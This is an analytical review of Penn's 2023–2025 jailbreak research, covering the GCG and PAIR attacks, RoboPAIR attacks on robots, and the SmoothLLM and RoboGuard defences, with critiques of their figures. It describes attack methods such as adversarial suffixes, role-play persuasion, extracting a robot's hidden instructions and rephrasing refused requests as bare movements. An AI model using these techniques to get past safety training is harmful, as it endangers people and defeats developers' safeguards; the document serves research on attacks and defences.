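# Jailbreak and robustness research at the University of Pennsylvania, 2023–2025

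## The researchers and the problem they took up

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) published a series of papers on jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Three professors, Eric Wong, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, led the work with doctoral students such as Alexander Robey and Patrick Chao. They are best known for PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, and for SmoothLLM, a defence placed around a model without retraining it. With colleagues at ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, they also built JailbreakBench, a shared benchmark for attacks and defences. From October 2024, part of the group extended the work to robots controlled by language models.

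### Safety training and jailbreaks

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it scraped from the internet. That text includes hate speech, malware and instructions for crimes, and the model can reproduce them. Developers therefore train the model further to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Much of the model's underlying knowledge remains in place. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described this further training as an after-the-fact repair of models already capable of harmful output.

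Safety training held up well against plain requests. Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to the commercial models of mid-2023 without any attack, and found that GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them, GPT-4 with 8.0%, and Claude and Google's PaLM-2 with none. A jailbreak is an addition to a request, or a rewording of it, meant to make the model comply.

The Penn papers treat jailbreaking as a search problem. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced PAIR, put it this way, with the notation slightly simplified here:

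> find *P* such that JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* ~ *T*(*P*)

*P* is the prompt, *T* is the target model (the model under attack) and *R* is its response. The tilde means that *R* is a random draw, because a language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore fail once and work the next time. In its experiments, the group removed most of this randomness by setting the target to pick the most likely token at every step. JUDGE returns 1 if the exchange counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it does not. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The usual summary figure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempted harmful requests for which JUDGE returns 1.

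### Why the judge matters

Everything in that formula except JUDGE is mechanical, and the group did not always define JUDGE in the same way. In *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the judge receives only the response, so it cannot determine whether the response fulfils the harmful goal. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), the judge receives both the response and the goal.

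The simplest judge in use in 2023 counted an attack as a success if the response contained none of the phrases on a list. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* included such a rule, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the roughly thirty strings used in its experiments, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and "Hello!".

Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse pancake recipes. Given a garbled request for a recipe, the model might reply that the question is a jumble of unrelated words. This reply gives no recipe, but the rule records a jailbreak because it contains none of the listed phrases. If the model instead says "Hello!" and then gives the full recipe, the rule records a refusal because "Hello!" is on the list. A human reader would reverse both verdicts. Robey and colleagues often received the first kind of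 reply when they altered too many characters of a prompt, and they warned that several judges, including the phrase list, count it as a jailbreak.

Chao and colleagues tested the phrase list on 100 prompts and responses, using the majority vote of three expert annotators as the correct label. The list was wrong in a fifth of the cases. It marked 23% of the harmless exchanges as jailbreaks and missed 16% of the real jailbreaks.

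The choice of judge still matters when a language model replaces the list. The PAIR and JailbreakBench papers both report an attack by Zou and colleagues on the same open model, Vicuna-13B, with the same 100 requests and the same default settings. The success rate was 56% with Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, as judge, and 80% with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. Other details of the two runs may also have differed, but the 24-point gap is reason enough to check which judge was used when reading any success rate from this period.

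### Kinds of access

An attacker's options depend on how much of the system they can inspect. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can compute how a small change to the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) add an intermediate grey-box case, in which the attacker knows part of the system. For example, the attacker may know a robot's planning model and instructions but be unable to access its low-level controls.

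### Handwritten jailbreaks and GCG

People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand. These were readable prompts that got the model to comply, often by giving it a role to play or a fictional setting, and enthusiasts collected them on sites such as Jailbreak Chat. A good template was easy to reuse but also easy to recognise once it became popular, so people had to keep devising new ones. When Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues tested the site's most popular template in 2024, it worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had patched its models against it.

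In July 2023 Zou and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI, showed that a computer could do the finding. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. The search does not try to make the model produce a whole harmful answer. It aims only at the opening words, an affirmative phrase that repeats the request, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. In symbols, GCG minimizes

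> loss = −log *p*(affirmative opening | request + suffix)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to that opening. The difficulty is that tokens are discrete: one can nudge a pixel slightly brighter, but not a word slightly towards another word. GCG handles this in a loop:

1. For each of the suffix's 20 positions, use the model's gradients (the slopes of the loss) to list the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising.
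2. Draw 512 single-token replacements at random from those lists and run the model on each to get its true loss.
3. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss, and start again.

The default is 500 rounds of 512 queries, which gives the figure the Penn papers repeatedly cite, about 256,000 queries to the model for each request. Chao and colleagues timed a run at 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The settings fix the 256,000 total, however, so it gives little indication of how early the attack finds a working suffix. An attacker can also spread the computation over many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests together and then tried it on 100 new ones, where it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

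GCG needs gradients, so it requires white-box access to the model it runs on. It drew attention because its suffixes also worked on other models, including commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues sent suffixes found on open models, unchanged, to closed ones and counted a request as broken if any of the suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These rates vary widely and apply to 2023 models, but they showed that an attacker could get past a model's safety training without access to its weights.

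When the Penn group took up the problem in the autumn of 2023, people had to write readable jailbreaks by hand. Automatic methods needed open weights and a great deal of computation, and they produced gibberish. PAIR was an attempt to get readable jailbreaks without the human labour, and SmoothLLM grew out of a weakness in the gibberish jailbreaks.

### The people and their earlier work

Wong worked on image classifiers before he studied jailbreaks. Researchers had long known that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. They call such altered images adversarial examples. Wong wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject at Carnegie Mellon under Zico Kolter, who later co-wrote the GCG paper. His main contribution was the provable defence, a way of training a network so that one can prove that no change below a stated size will alter its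 answer. The method in his 2018 paper with Kolter computes an outer bound on the network's possible outputs under any permitted change, then trains the network against the worst case within that bound. In 2020 he and two co-authors showed how to do adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, with much less computation. After two years at MIT, he joined Penn in 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Wong, 2025).

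Hassani and Pappas work in Penn's department of electrical and systems engineering, and Robey was their doctoral student. His thesis, Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, shows how their research developed. Three chapters deal with small perturbations of images, including a method that trades off average against worst-case performance. Four more cover distribution shift, which occurs when a network is used on data unlike its training data, as when a medical classifier is given scans from a new hospital. Only the last three chapters, which are the PAIR, SmoothLLM and JailbreakBench papers, concern language models. Wong and Kolter sat on the thesis committee.

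*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, by Natalie Maus, Chao, Wong and Jacob Gardner, all at Penn, connects the older work to the new. It appeared in February 2023, five months before GCG. The four researchers looked for short strings that push a generative model towards an output of the attacker's choosing, using only queries to the model. Because tokens are discrete, they searched in a continuous space where each token has a position. An optimizer proposes a point, the method moves it to the nearest real token, the model runs on the result, and a score on the output guides the next proposal.

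Four tokens placed in front of "a picture of the ocean" made the image generator Stable Diffusion draw aircraft, even though the search for those tokens could not use words related to aircraft. On this version of the task, the hardest, the better of two optimizers succeeded for 25% of ordinary target classes and 37.3% of broader ones, with up to 10,000 prompts per attempt. For text, Maus and colleagues chose a mild goal, making Vicuna produce improbable or irrelevant sentences. They did not test harmful requests, but remarked that such methods could bypass a model's safeguards and so jailbreak it. They minimized an average loss over the model's responses, and the later papers made a small formal change by replacing that loss with a judge.

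The papers came from overlapping groups of researchers rather than a single laboratory. Maus and Gardner do not appear on the later jailbreak papers discussed here. Chao, a doctoral student in statistics, and the statistician Edgar Dobriban worked on PAIR and JailbreakBench but not on SmoothLLM. Zachary Ravichandran and Vijay Kumar joined for the two robot papers, which Wong did not work on. Robey, Hassani and Pappas are the only people on all five papers from SmoothLLM onwards.

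The research had several funders. In the benchmark paper, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues thank the US Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Sloan Foundation for supporting Chao and Dobriban, and the NSF data-science institute EnCORE for supporting Robey, Hassani and Pappas. Amazon funded a fellowship for Robey and a research award for Wong, who values the award at $120,000 in cash and computing. Among the European partners, Maksym Andriushchenko held Google and Open Philanthropy fellowships, and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse supported Edoardo Debenedetti. For the later robot defence, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) credit the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an Army Research Laboratory programme, the NSF and the AI institute TILOS.

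### Chronology and later posts

- **5 October 2023.** Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas posted SmoothLLM.
- **12 October 2023.** Chao, Robey, Dobriban, Hassani, Pappas and Wong posted PAIR. They also presented it at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that year.
- **Spring 2024.** The group and its European partners released JailbreakBench, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024.
- **October 2024.** The robotics team posted RoboPAIR, a version of PAIR for attacking robots.
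- **March 2025.** The same team posted RoboGuard, a defence for robots. A journal accepted the paper in February 2026.
- **2025.** PAIR and SmoothLLM came out in peer-reviewed form, PAIR at the security conference SaTML and SmoothLLM in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.
- **September 2025.** Robey's 2024 thesis appeared on the preprint server arXiv.

SmoothLLM and PAIR date from October 2023, but the group revised SmoothLLM until at least June 2024 and PAIR until July 2024, and the revised texts include experiments that nobody could have run in 2023. For example, the PAIR workshop abstract by Chao and colleagues lists the PaLM family among its targets. The July 2024 text lists Google's Gemini instead and takes its test requests from JailbreakBench.

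Robey had left Penn before the robot work appeared. According to his CV, he finished his doctorate in August 2024 and began two posts that September, as a postdoctoral researcher with Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and as a consultant to the AI security company Gray Swan. He lists May 2026 as the end date for both. He has continued to publish on jailbreaks, including a 2026 journal article, listed in ML Anthology, on those that unfold over several turns of conversation. Wong appears to still be at Penn, since a student profile on Penn Engineering's website in July 2026 named him as an adviser. The accepted RoboGuard paper lists only Penn and Carnegie Mellon as institutions, which is consistent with Hassani and Pappas having stayed at Penn.

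## PAIR and RoboPAIR: attacks written by one model against another

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao and colleagues based it on social engineering, in which an attacker talks someone into giving away a password, and used a language model as the attacker.

### How the loop works

An experimenter starts a run by giving the attacker model a harmful goal, a broad style of persuasion and a few worked examples. Each round then has four steps:

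1. The attacker model writes a short assessment of the previous attempt, followed by a new candidate prompt.
2. The target model receives the candidate and answers it.
3. The judge reads the candidate and the answer and decides whether they amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they do, the run ends. If not, the candidate, the answer and the verdict go into the attacker model's conversation history, and the next round begins.

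Only the attacker model keeps a history. The target receives each candidate as the first message of a new conversation, so its earlier refusals don't affect its next answer. The written assessment in step 1 is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving a result. It also leaves a readable record of why each prompt changed. None of the steps requires the target's weights.

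Chao and colleagues acknowledge that PAIR resembles the iterative version of Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier system in which a model proposes and selects instructions for ordinary tasks. PAIR adds much more detailed guidance and examples specific to jailbreaking.

A single conversation can get stuck on an approach that doesn't work, so PAIR runs many in parallel. With *N* streams of at most *K* rounds each, it sends the target at most *N* × *K* queries. The group chose 30 streams of up to 3 rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. It divided the streams among three styles of persuasion: role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna.

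The group mainly used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, as the attacker. With Vicuna as the target, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although the paper counts GPT-3.5 as the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered with the attacks and that it broke the required output format more often, since experimenters can enforce a format more easily on an open model.

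### Results on the models of 2023 and early 2024

The main test used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, with Llama Guard as judge. The first two columns of figures below come from Chao and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them, counting each failed run as the full 90 queries.

| Target model | Success rate | Mean queries in successful runs | Queries per success, failed runs included |
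|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | about 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | about 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | about 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | about 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | – |

PAIR therefore worked well on some leading models of the time and hardly at all on others. Chao and colleagues attribute the resistance of Llama-2 and the Claude models to their extensive safety training, and suggest that an attacker would have to rework PAIR's instructions by hand to make progress against them.

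On the two open models, PAIR did better than GCG, which succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% to Llama-2. But GCG did better on Llama-2 in an appendix test that used 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection, and Vicuna as the attacker model. In that test, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests and PAIR on 10%.

The difference in resources is much better established. A successful attack on Vicuna took PAIR about 34 seconds and $0.03 in fees, with no graphics processor. A GCG run took 1.8 hours and used 72 gigabytes of graphics memory. Vicuna was the easiest of the seven targets, so these are PAIR's best figures, but anyone with a laptop could still run an attack that was several times as expensive.

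The judge's errors make the success rates less exact than they look. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it is open and rarely raises a false alarm. On their 100 hand-labelled exchanges, it marked 7% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The misses should lower PAIR's measured success rate, but the false alarms should raise it, because the search stops at the first positive verdict and has up to 90 chances to get a mistaken one. Determining which effect is larger would require human labels on the final responses.

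PAIR's prompts also worked on other models. Of those that had worked on GPT-4, 71% worked unchanged on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini. Of the prompts found on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, with 57% to PAIR's 52%. Almost none of these transfer attacks worked on Llama-2 or the Claude models. Chao and colleagues think that readable prompts transfer because they exploit weaknesses common to models trained on similar text.

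### The claim of twenty queries

Chao and colleagues put "in Twenty Queries" in their title and wrote in their abstract that PAIR often needs fewer than twenty. In the main test, the mean number of queries was below twenty only for Vicuna and Claude-1, and the Claude-1 mean comes from just three successes. The title fits the older AdvBench test better and seems to date from it. The means in that test were 11.9 queries on Vicuna, 14.6 on Gemini, 15.6 on GPT-3.5 and 16.6 on GPT-4.

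These averages all leave out failed runs. Someone attacking GPT-4 cannot tell in advance which requests will succeed, so they also use queries on ones that fail. Counting those queries, each success takes about 121, roughly five times the published figure but still far fewer than GCG's 256,000.

Chao and colleagues understate PAIR's efficiency advantage over GCG. They describe PAIR as more than 250 times as efficient, which matches the appendix's 5,120 queries for GCG divided by twenty. With the 256,000 queries in their main table, the ratio would be about 12,800.

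Later writers have sometimes mistaken twenty queries for PAIR's limit. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for instance, describes PAIR as refining prompts in up to twenty queries, but the published experiments allowed 90. A defence tested with twenty queries per request has faced a considerably weaker attack than the one in the PAIR paper.

### How much refinement adds

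PAIR may succeed because its attacker model writes 30 different prompts at a setting that encourages variety, and one of them might work whether or not the model reads the replies. This is a simpler explanation than refinement, the step emphasized in PAIR's name, in which the attacker model learns from a refusal and tries something better.

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR's streams to a depth of 12 rounds and found that jailbreaks were most likely to appear in the first or second, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. When they removed the written assessment, success on Vicuna dropped from 93% to 87%. But the standard configuration scored 93% in this experiment and 88% in the main table, so the six-point drop is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same attack. Removing the worked examples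 had a larger effect, lowering success to 76%.

In *LIAR*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using 90 queries to attack GPT-3.5, with the same attacker model and judge as the Penn group. Thirty streams of three rounds succeeded on 98.8% of requests, while 90 independent first attempts, with no feedback, succeeded on 92.7%. They concluded that most of PAIR's success comes from best-of-*N* sampling, or drawing many candidates and keeping one that works.

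Their conclusion favors the rival attack they were proposing, which relies on sampling alone, but the numbers support it. Refinement still broke most of the requests that sampling had left, cutting the share on which the attack failed from 7.3% to 1.2%. Because sampling alone succeeded on 93% of requests, the test had little room to show a larger benefit, and it would be more informative on a model that is harder for PAIR to jailbreak. The Penn group had measured a success rate of only 51% on GPT-3.5 with nominally similar settings, so the two set-ups must have differed in some way.

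Later rounds of refinement also added little against Llama-2, a harder target. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), including Hassani and Pappas, ran PAIR against it for 15 rounds. Only two jailbreaks, 11% of the total, came after the third round. After a few refusals, the attacker model tended to drift from the original goal and ask for something harmless. This is predictable with yes-or-no feedback, because a refusal doesn't show whether the last prompt came close.

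Their method replaces the verdict with a graded signal, GCG's measure of how likely a model is to begin its response with an affirmative phrase. It then uses more model calls to turn this signal into advice for the attacker model. With three open models supplying the signal, the method jailbroke o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on 56% of 50 requests, compared with 16% for PAIR.

### Why a chatbot attack did poorly on robots

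In October 2024 the Penn group applied PAIR to robots. In the systems they studied, a language model turns a person's instruction into a plan or a short program, built from the functions that the robot's software offers (its application programming interface, or API), such as walking a set distance or taking a picture. A jailbreak succeeds here only if the robot does something harmful, so getting the model to write harmful text is not enough.

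Robey and colleagues found two reasons why PAIR often fell short when attacking robots. Its prompts tended to ask for information, such as a story or a tutorial, when the attacker needed the robot to act. Even when the model produced code, the code often called functions that did not exist on the robot or ignored obstacles in the room.

RoboPAIR keeps PAIR's loop and adds robot-specific prompts and a syntax checker. The attacker model receives the robot's list of functions and examples of harmful actions, and the judge is instructed to consider whether the response contains code. The syntax checker, a fourth model, scores whether the robot could run that code. The loop ends early only when both the judge and the checker give a high enough score. GPT-4 filled the roles of attacker, judge and checker.

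PAIR also runs 30 conversations at once, which a robot cannot do, so RoboPAIR follows one line of attack for up to ten rounds.

### Three robots, seven actions, five trials

The group chose three systems that differ in how much an attacker can inspect. Nvidia's Dolphins is an open language model for self-driving that reads a short video and proposes a driving plan, and the attacker has white-box access to it. The Jackal is a wheeled research vehicle from Clearpath Robotics, which the group paired with a GPT-4o planner and treated as a grey-box case. Unitree's Go2 is a commercial robot dog that passes voice commands to an OpenAI model, and the attacker has only black-box access.

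Each system was tested on seven harmful actions, with five trials of each. For Dolphins, these were driving plans, such as hitting pedestrians in a crosswalk or running a red light. For the two robots, they included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone, spying on people and colliding with a person. Two human annotators checked the results.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
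| Direct request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
| Request repeated with fewer details | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
| Handwritten template | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
| PAIR | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect score of 35 out of 35 on each system means that it succeeded on seven tasks, because five trials of the same action are not separate tests. The Dolphins trials produced only text plans, and no vehicle moved. The comparison with PAIR changes both the instructions and the syntax checker, so it does not show which mattered. RoboPAIR's first attempt on Dolphins usually succeeded, which suggests that knowing what to ask for mattered more there than feedback.

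The attacks on the Go2 were transfer attacks. Robey and colleagues first got the robot to reveal its hidden instructions, including its list of functions, by asking for them. They then ran PAIR and RoboPAIR against OpenAI's models with those instructions, and read the finished prompts aloud to the robot through its phone app. They counted a success only if the robot physically performed the action. Because Unitree had not disclosed which model the Go2 used, they repeated the search with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3.5. PAIR then succeeded 13 times out of 35, and RoboPAIR again succeeded all 35 times. They describe this as the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot in actual use.

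### Were the robots aligned at all?

The second and third rows of the table are harder to dismiss than the last. After a robot refuses a harmful request, the experimenter asks for only the movements, without naming their purpose. This requires no algorithm, and the robots complied in 101 of 105 trials. A handwritten template, a kind of jailbreak already old in 2023, worked in 94.

Robey and colleagues asked whether automated attacks such as RoboPAIR were necessary, and called robots of this kind "fundamentally unaligned", even for people who are not trying to attack them. That is a strong claim, given that the three systems refused direct requests in 96 of 105 trials. Safety training had clearly carried over to some extent, but it had taught the models to refuse requests that described harm in certain ways. When a request left out those descriptions, the models no longer refused, even though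 the robot's movement was the same.

One could object that a robot that walks forward on command is doing its job, and that calling this a jailbreak sets an impossible standard. The earlier refused request weakens the objection, because the harmful purpose was still in the conversation when the robot obeyed. But the objection has some merit, because walking forward is harmful only if someone is in the way, unlike instructions for making a bomb, which are dangerous wherever they appear. A model that judges only the words cannot tell whether someone is in the way, and better refusal training on text would not help it much.

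For the same reason, the gap between PAIR and RoboPAIR is weak evidence of how well the robots' safeguards worked. On the Jackal, PAIR failed in 30 of 35 trials, and Robey and colleagues attributed its low score to misuse of the planner's functions. The prompts often got past the model's safety training but produced output the vehicle couldn't execute. A low attack success rate on a robot can therefore result from a poorly designed attack as easily as from effective safeguards.

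### Disclosure and reception

Before publishing, the group sent a draft to leading AI companies and to all three manufacturers, and the paper thanks the manufacturers' representatives for discussing it. *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024), the university's announcement, added that Penn was working with the companies on safety testing. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, Choi's article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, noted that none of the three manufacturers replied to requests for comment. Neither account mentions a change to any of the products.

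Robey and colleagues argued that publishing the attack would not lead to imminent catastrophe. Attacking the Jackal or the Go2 required physical access to the robot, and none of the systems could plan and carry out harm without detailed prompting. They hoped that publishing the attack would speed up work on defences, as published attacks on chatbots had done.

Robotics researchers quickly adopted RoboPAIR as the standard automated attack. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts it with BadRobot, a set of handwritten attacks on robots, and *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (October 2026) still makes the same contrast.

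In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey led from the University of Sydney, Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) call the syntax checker RoboPAIR's key innovation. They also describe POEX, a later attack that tests whether a plan makes physical and logical sense as well as whether it runs. Their main criticism of both attacks is that they need a lot of computation, many queries and significant access to the target, which could limit their use against a commercial robot that accepts only voice commands.

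The point about access is fair, since RoboPAIR depends on the list of functions and the attacker has to be near the robot. The point about queries applies less well to RoboPAIR, because it stops after ten rounds, and on the Go2 the group searched offline and spoke only the finished prompts. The template and the repeated request take almost no effort, so the effort RoboPAIR requires would not have protected these robots anyway.

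Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University argue in *RoboJailBench* that early studies of robot jailbreaks, including RoboPAIR, used small, improvised sets of tasks and concentrated on blocking harmful commands while neglecting whether a robot could still follow safe ones. Their benchmark covers 18 categories of harm and pairs each harmful instruction with a harmless one for the same scene, such as ramming an object and steering around it. RoboPAIR's seven actions per robot are indeed a small sample. The complaint about harmless commands applies more to defences than to an attack, but the pairing suits the problem that Robey and colleagues had identified, because a robot can pass only by distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of the same abilities in the same place.

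The Penn researchers have since focused mainly on context. In April 2026, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argued in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*) that robots need layered safeguards that take account of their surroundings. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they propose explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and training data that shows when an action is safe or unsafe.

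## SmoothLLM and RoboGuard: defences placed around a model

GCG searches for one exact string of tokens, and Robey and colleagues found that changing a few characters usually stops the resulting suffix from working. SmoothLLM exploits this weakness by randomly changing characters in every prompt before it reaches the model. It needs neither retraining nor access to the weights, so developers can use it with commercial models as easily as with open ones.

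### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM handles each incoming prompt in five steps:

1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt.
2. It randomly alters *q*% of the characters in each copy.
3. It sends every copy to the model and collects the *N* responses.
4. A judge marks each response as a jailbreak or not, and the majority decides. A tie counts as "not a jailbreak".
5. It returns a randomly chosen response that agrees with the vote.

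Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of alteration. A "swap" replaces scattered characters with random ones, an "insert" adds random characters at scattered points, and a "patch" replaces a block of consecutive characters. All three can alter any part of the prompt, because it is unknown whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

In step 5, the vote in effect determines whether SmoothLLM answers or refuses. If most of the responses count as jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Blocking these responses would also block correct answers to ordinary users' harmless questions, because those also count as jailbreaks under the phrase list.

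The voting comes from randomized smoothing, which makes image classifiers robust by taking a vote over many randomly altered copies of an image. With images, one can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the vote. An adversarial suffix is a large change, making up more than half of the average attacked prompt for Llama-2. SmoothLLM's guarantee therefore relies instead on the assumption that the attack is fragile.

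### The guarantee and its premises

The proof has three main premises:

1. **The suffix has a sharp breaking point.** Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if it fails exactly when *k* or more of its characters change. With fewer changes, it always works.
2. **Changes to the request make no difference.** The definition of *k*-instability leaves the harmful request intact, but SmoothLLM alters the request as well. The proof counts only the changes in the suffix.
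3. **The judge is right.** The same function casts the votes and decides whether the defence succeeded, so the proof does not allow for a jailbreak that the judge misses.

SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, so each has the same probability α of being safe. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies are safe:

> P(success) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

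If α is 0.7, the defence succeeds with probability 0.91 for two copies and 0.95 for ten. If α is 0.4, the probability falls from 0.64 for two copies to 0.37 for ten. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to match the more common outcome, so it helps in the long run only if most copies are safe.

Two copies do so well because the tie rule requires only one of them to be safe. With three copies and α at 0.7, the probability of success drops to 0.78. Robey and colleagues plot their guarantee only for even values of *N*, which give the most favourable results.

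The value of α depends on *k*, on *q* and on how much of the prompt is suffix. Suppose that the prompt has *m* characters, of which *s* are suffix, and that a swap picks *M* positions at random. The probability that exactly *i* of those positions fall in the suffix is

> C(*s*, *i*) × C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*)

One then adds up the cases in which at least *k* suffix characters change, allowing for the 1% chance that a random replacement matches the original. The published formula and its proof mistakenly use C(*M*, *i*) instead of C(*s*, *i*). This error would make α almost zero at settings for which the paper reports a strong guarantee, so the plots presumably used the correct count.

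The average attacked prompt for Llama-2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At *q* = 5%, a swap picks eight positions. For a suffix with *k* = 5, α is then only 0.51, and the defence succeeds with probability 0.66 when it uses ten copies. Raising *q* to 10% increases α to 0.99 and makes success almost certain. For a tougher suffix with *k* = 8, α at *q* = 5% is about 0.01, and the defence nearly always fails. The guarantee is therefore not very informative unless *k* is known, and Robey and colleagues calculated it for assumed values of 2, 5 and 8 without measuring *k* for individual suffixes.

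The SmoothLLM paper bases its claim that adversarial suffixes are fragile on a test in which altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. Another of its results suggests that a single altered copy of a prompt is less reliable than this. With two copies and swaps at *q* = 10%, the attack still succeeded on 13.9% of requests to Vicuna. With two copies, the defence fails only if both count as jailbreaks, so a single copy must have counted as one at least that often. The phrase list may have wrongly counted some of these as jailbreaks.

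The voting formula needs only α, so one could drop the assumption of a sharp breaking point and estimate α directly by altering a prompt many times and counting the safe responses. That would be more realistic, but the guarantee would cover only the prompts tested, and an attacker might find another with a low α.

### Results against GCG

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 52% of those to Llama-2. With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut both rates below 1%. Even two copies at *q* = 10% reduced the rate on Llama-2 to 3.1%.

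These are good results, although the main comparison somewhat overstates how well the defence works. Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with five values of *q* and six of *N*, and plotted the best combination. They suggest that a developer could choose the best combination this way in practice, but a developer doesn't know which attack is coming.

A perplexity filter, a much simpler defence, was also effective against GCG. With one check per prompt, it rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, as it does to most GCG suffixes. In the group's own comparison on four models, the filter reduced GCG's average success rate from 23.75% to 0.5%, and SmoothLLM reduced it to 0.75%. SmoothLLM was more effective against PAIR, reducing the average success rate from 53% to about 21%, compared with about 36% for the filter.

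Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM puts most of the computational burden on the attacker, since it makes at most 20 queries per prompt, a tiny fraction of the number GCG uses to find a suffix. But the defender has to run extra queries on every prompt from every user, while an attacker only has to find a suffix once. The argument also hardly applies to PAIR, which makes few queries itself.

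### Attacks in readable language

PAIR's prompts do not depend on an exact string, since a model can usually still read a role-play scenario with a few typing errors. The group measured SmoothLLM's effect on PAIR in the papers on PAIR, SmoothLLM and JailbreakBench, each time with ten copies of the prompt. Each cell below gives PAIR's success rate without and then with SmoothLLM.

| Paper | *q* | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
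|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 10% | 88% → 39% | 51% → 10% | 48% → 25% |
| SmoothLLM | 5% | 82% → 47% | 76% → 12% | 50% → 25% |
| JailbreakBench | 10% | 69% → 55% | 71% → 5% | 34% → 19% |

SmoothLLM worked well on GPT-3.5, removed about half of the successful attacks on GPT-4, and was least consistent on Vicuna. At the same *q*, it removed more than half of the successful attacks on Vicuna in the PAIR paper but only a fifth in JailbreakBench.

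The disagreement is larger for an attack that joins a handwritten template to a suffix found by random search. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of a random-search attack to nearly zero. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues found that, with SmoothLLM in place, the attack still succeeded on 68% of requests to Vicuna and 56% to GPT-4, down from 89% and 78%. The defence worked on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, where the attack succeeded on 0% and 4% of requests.

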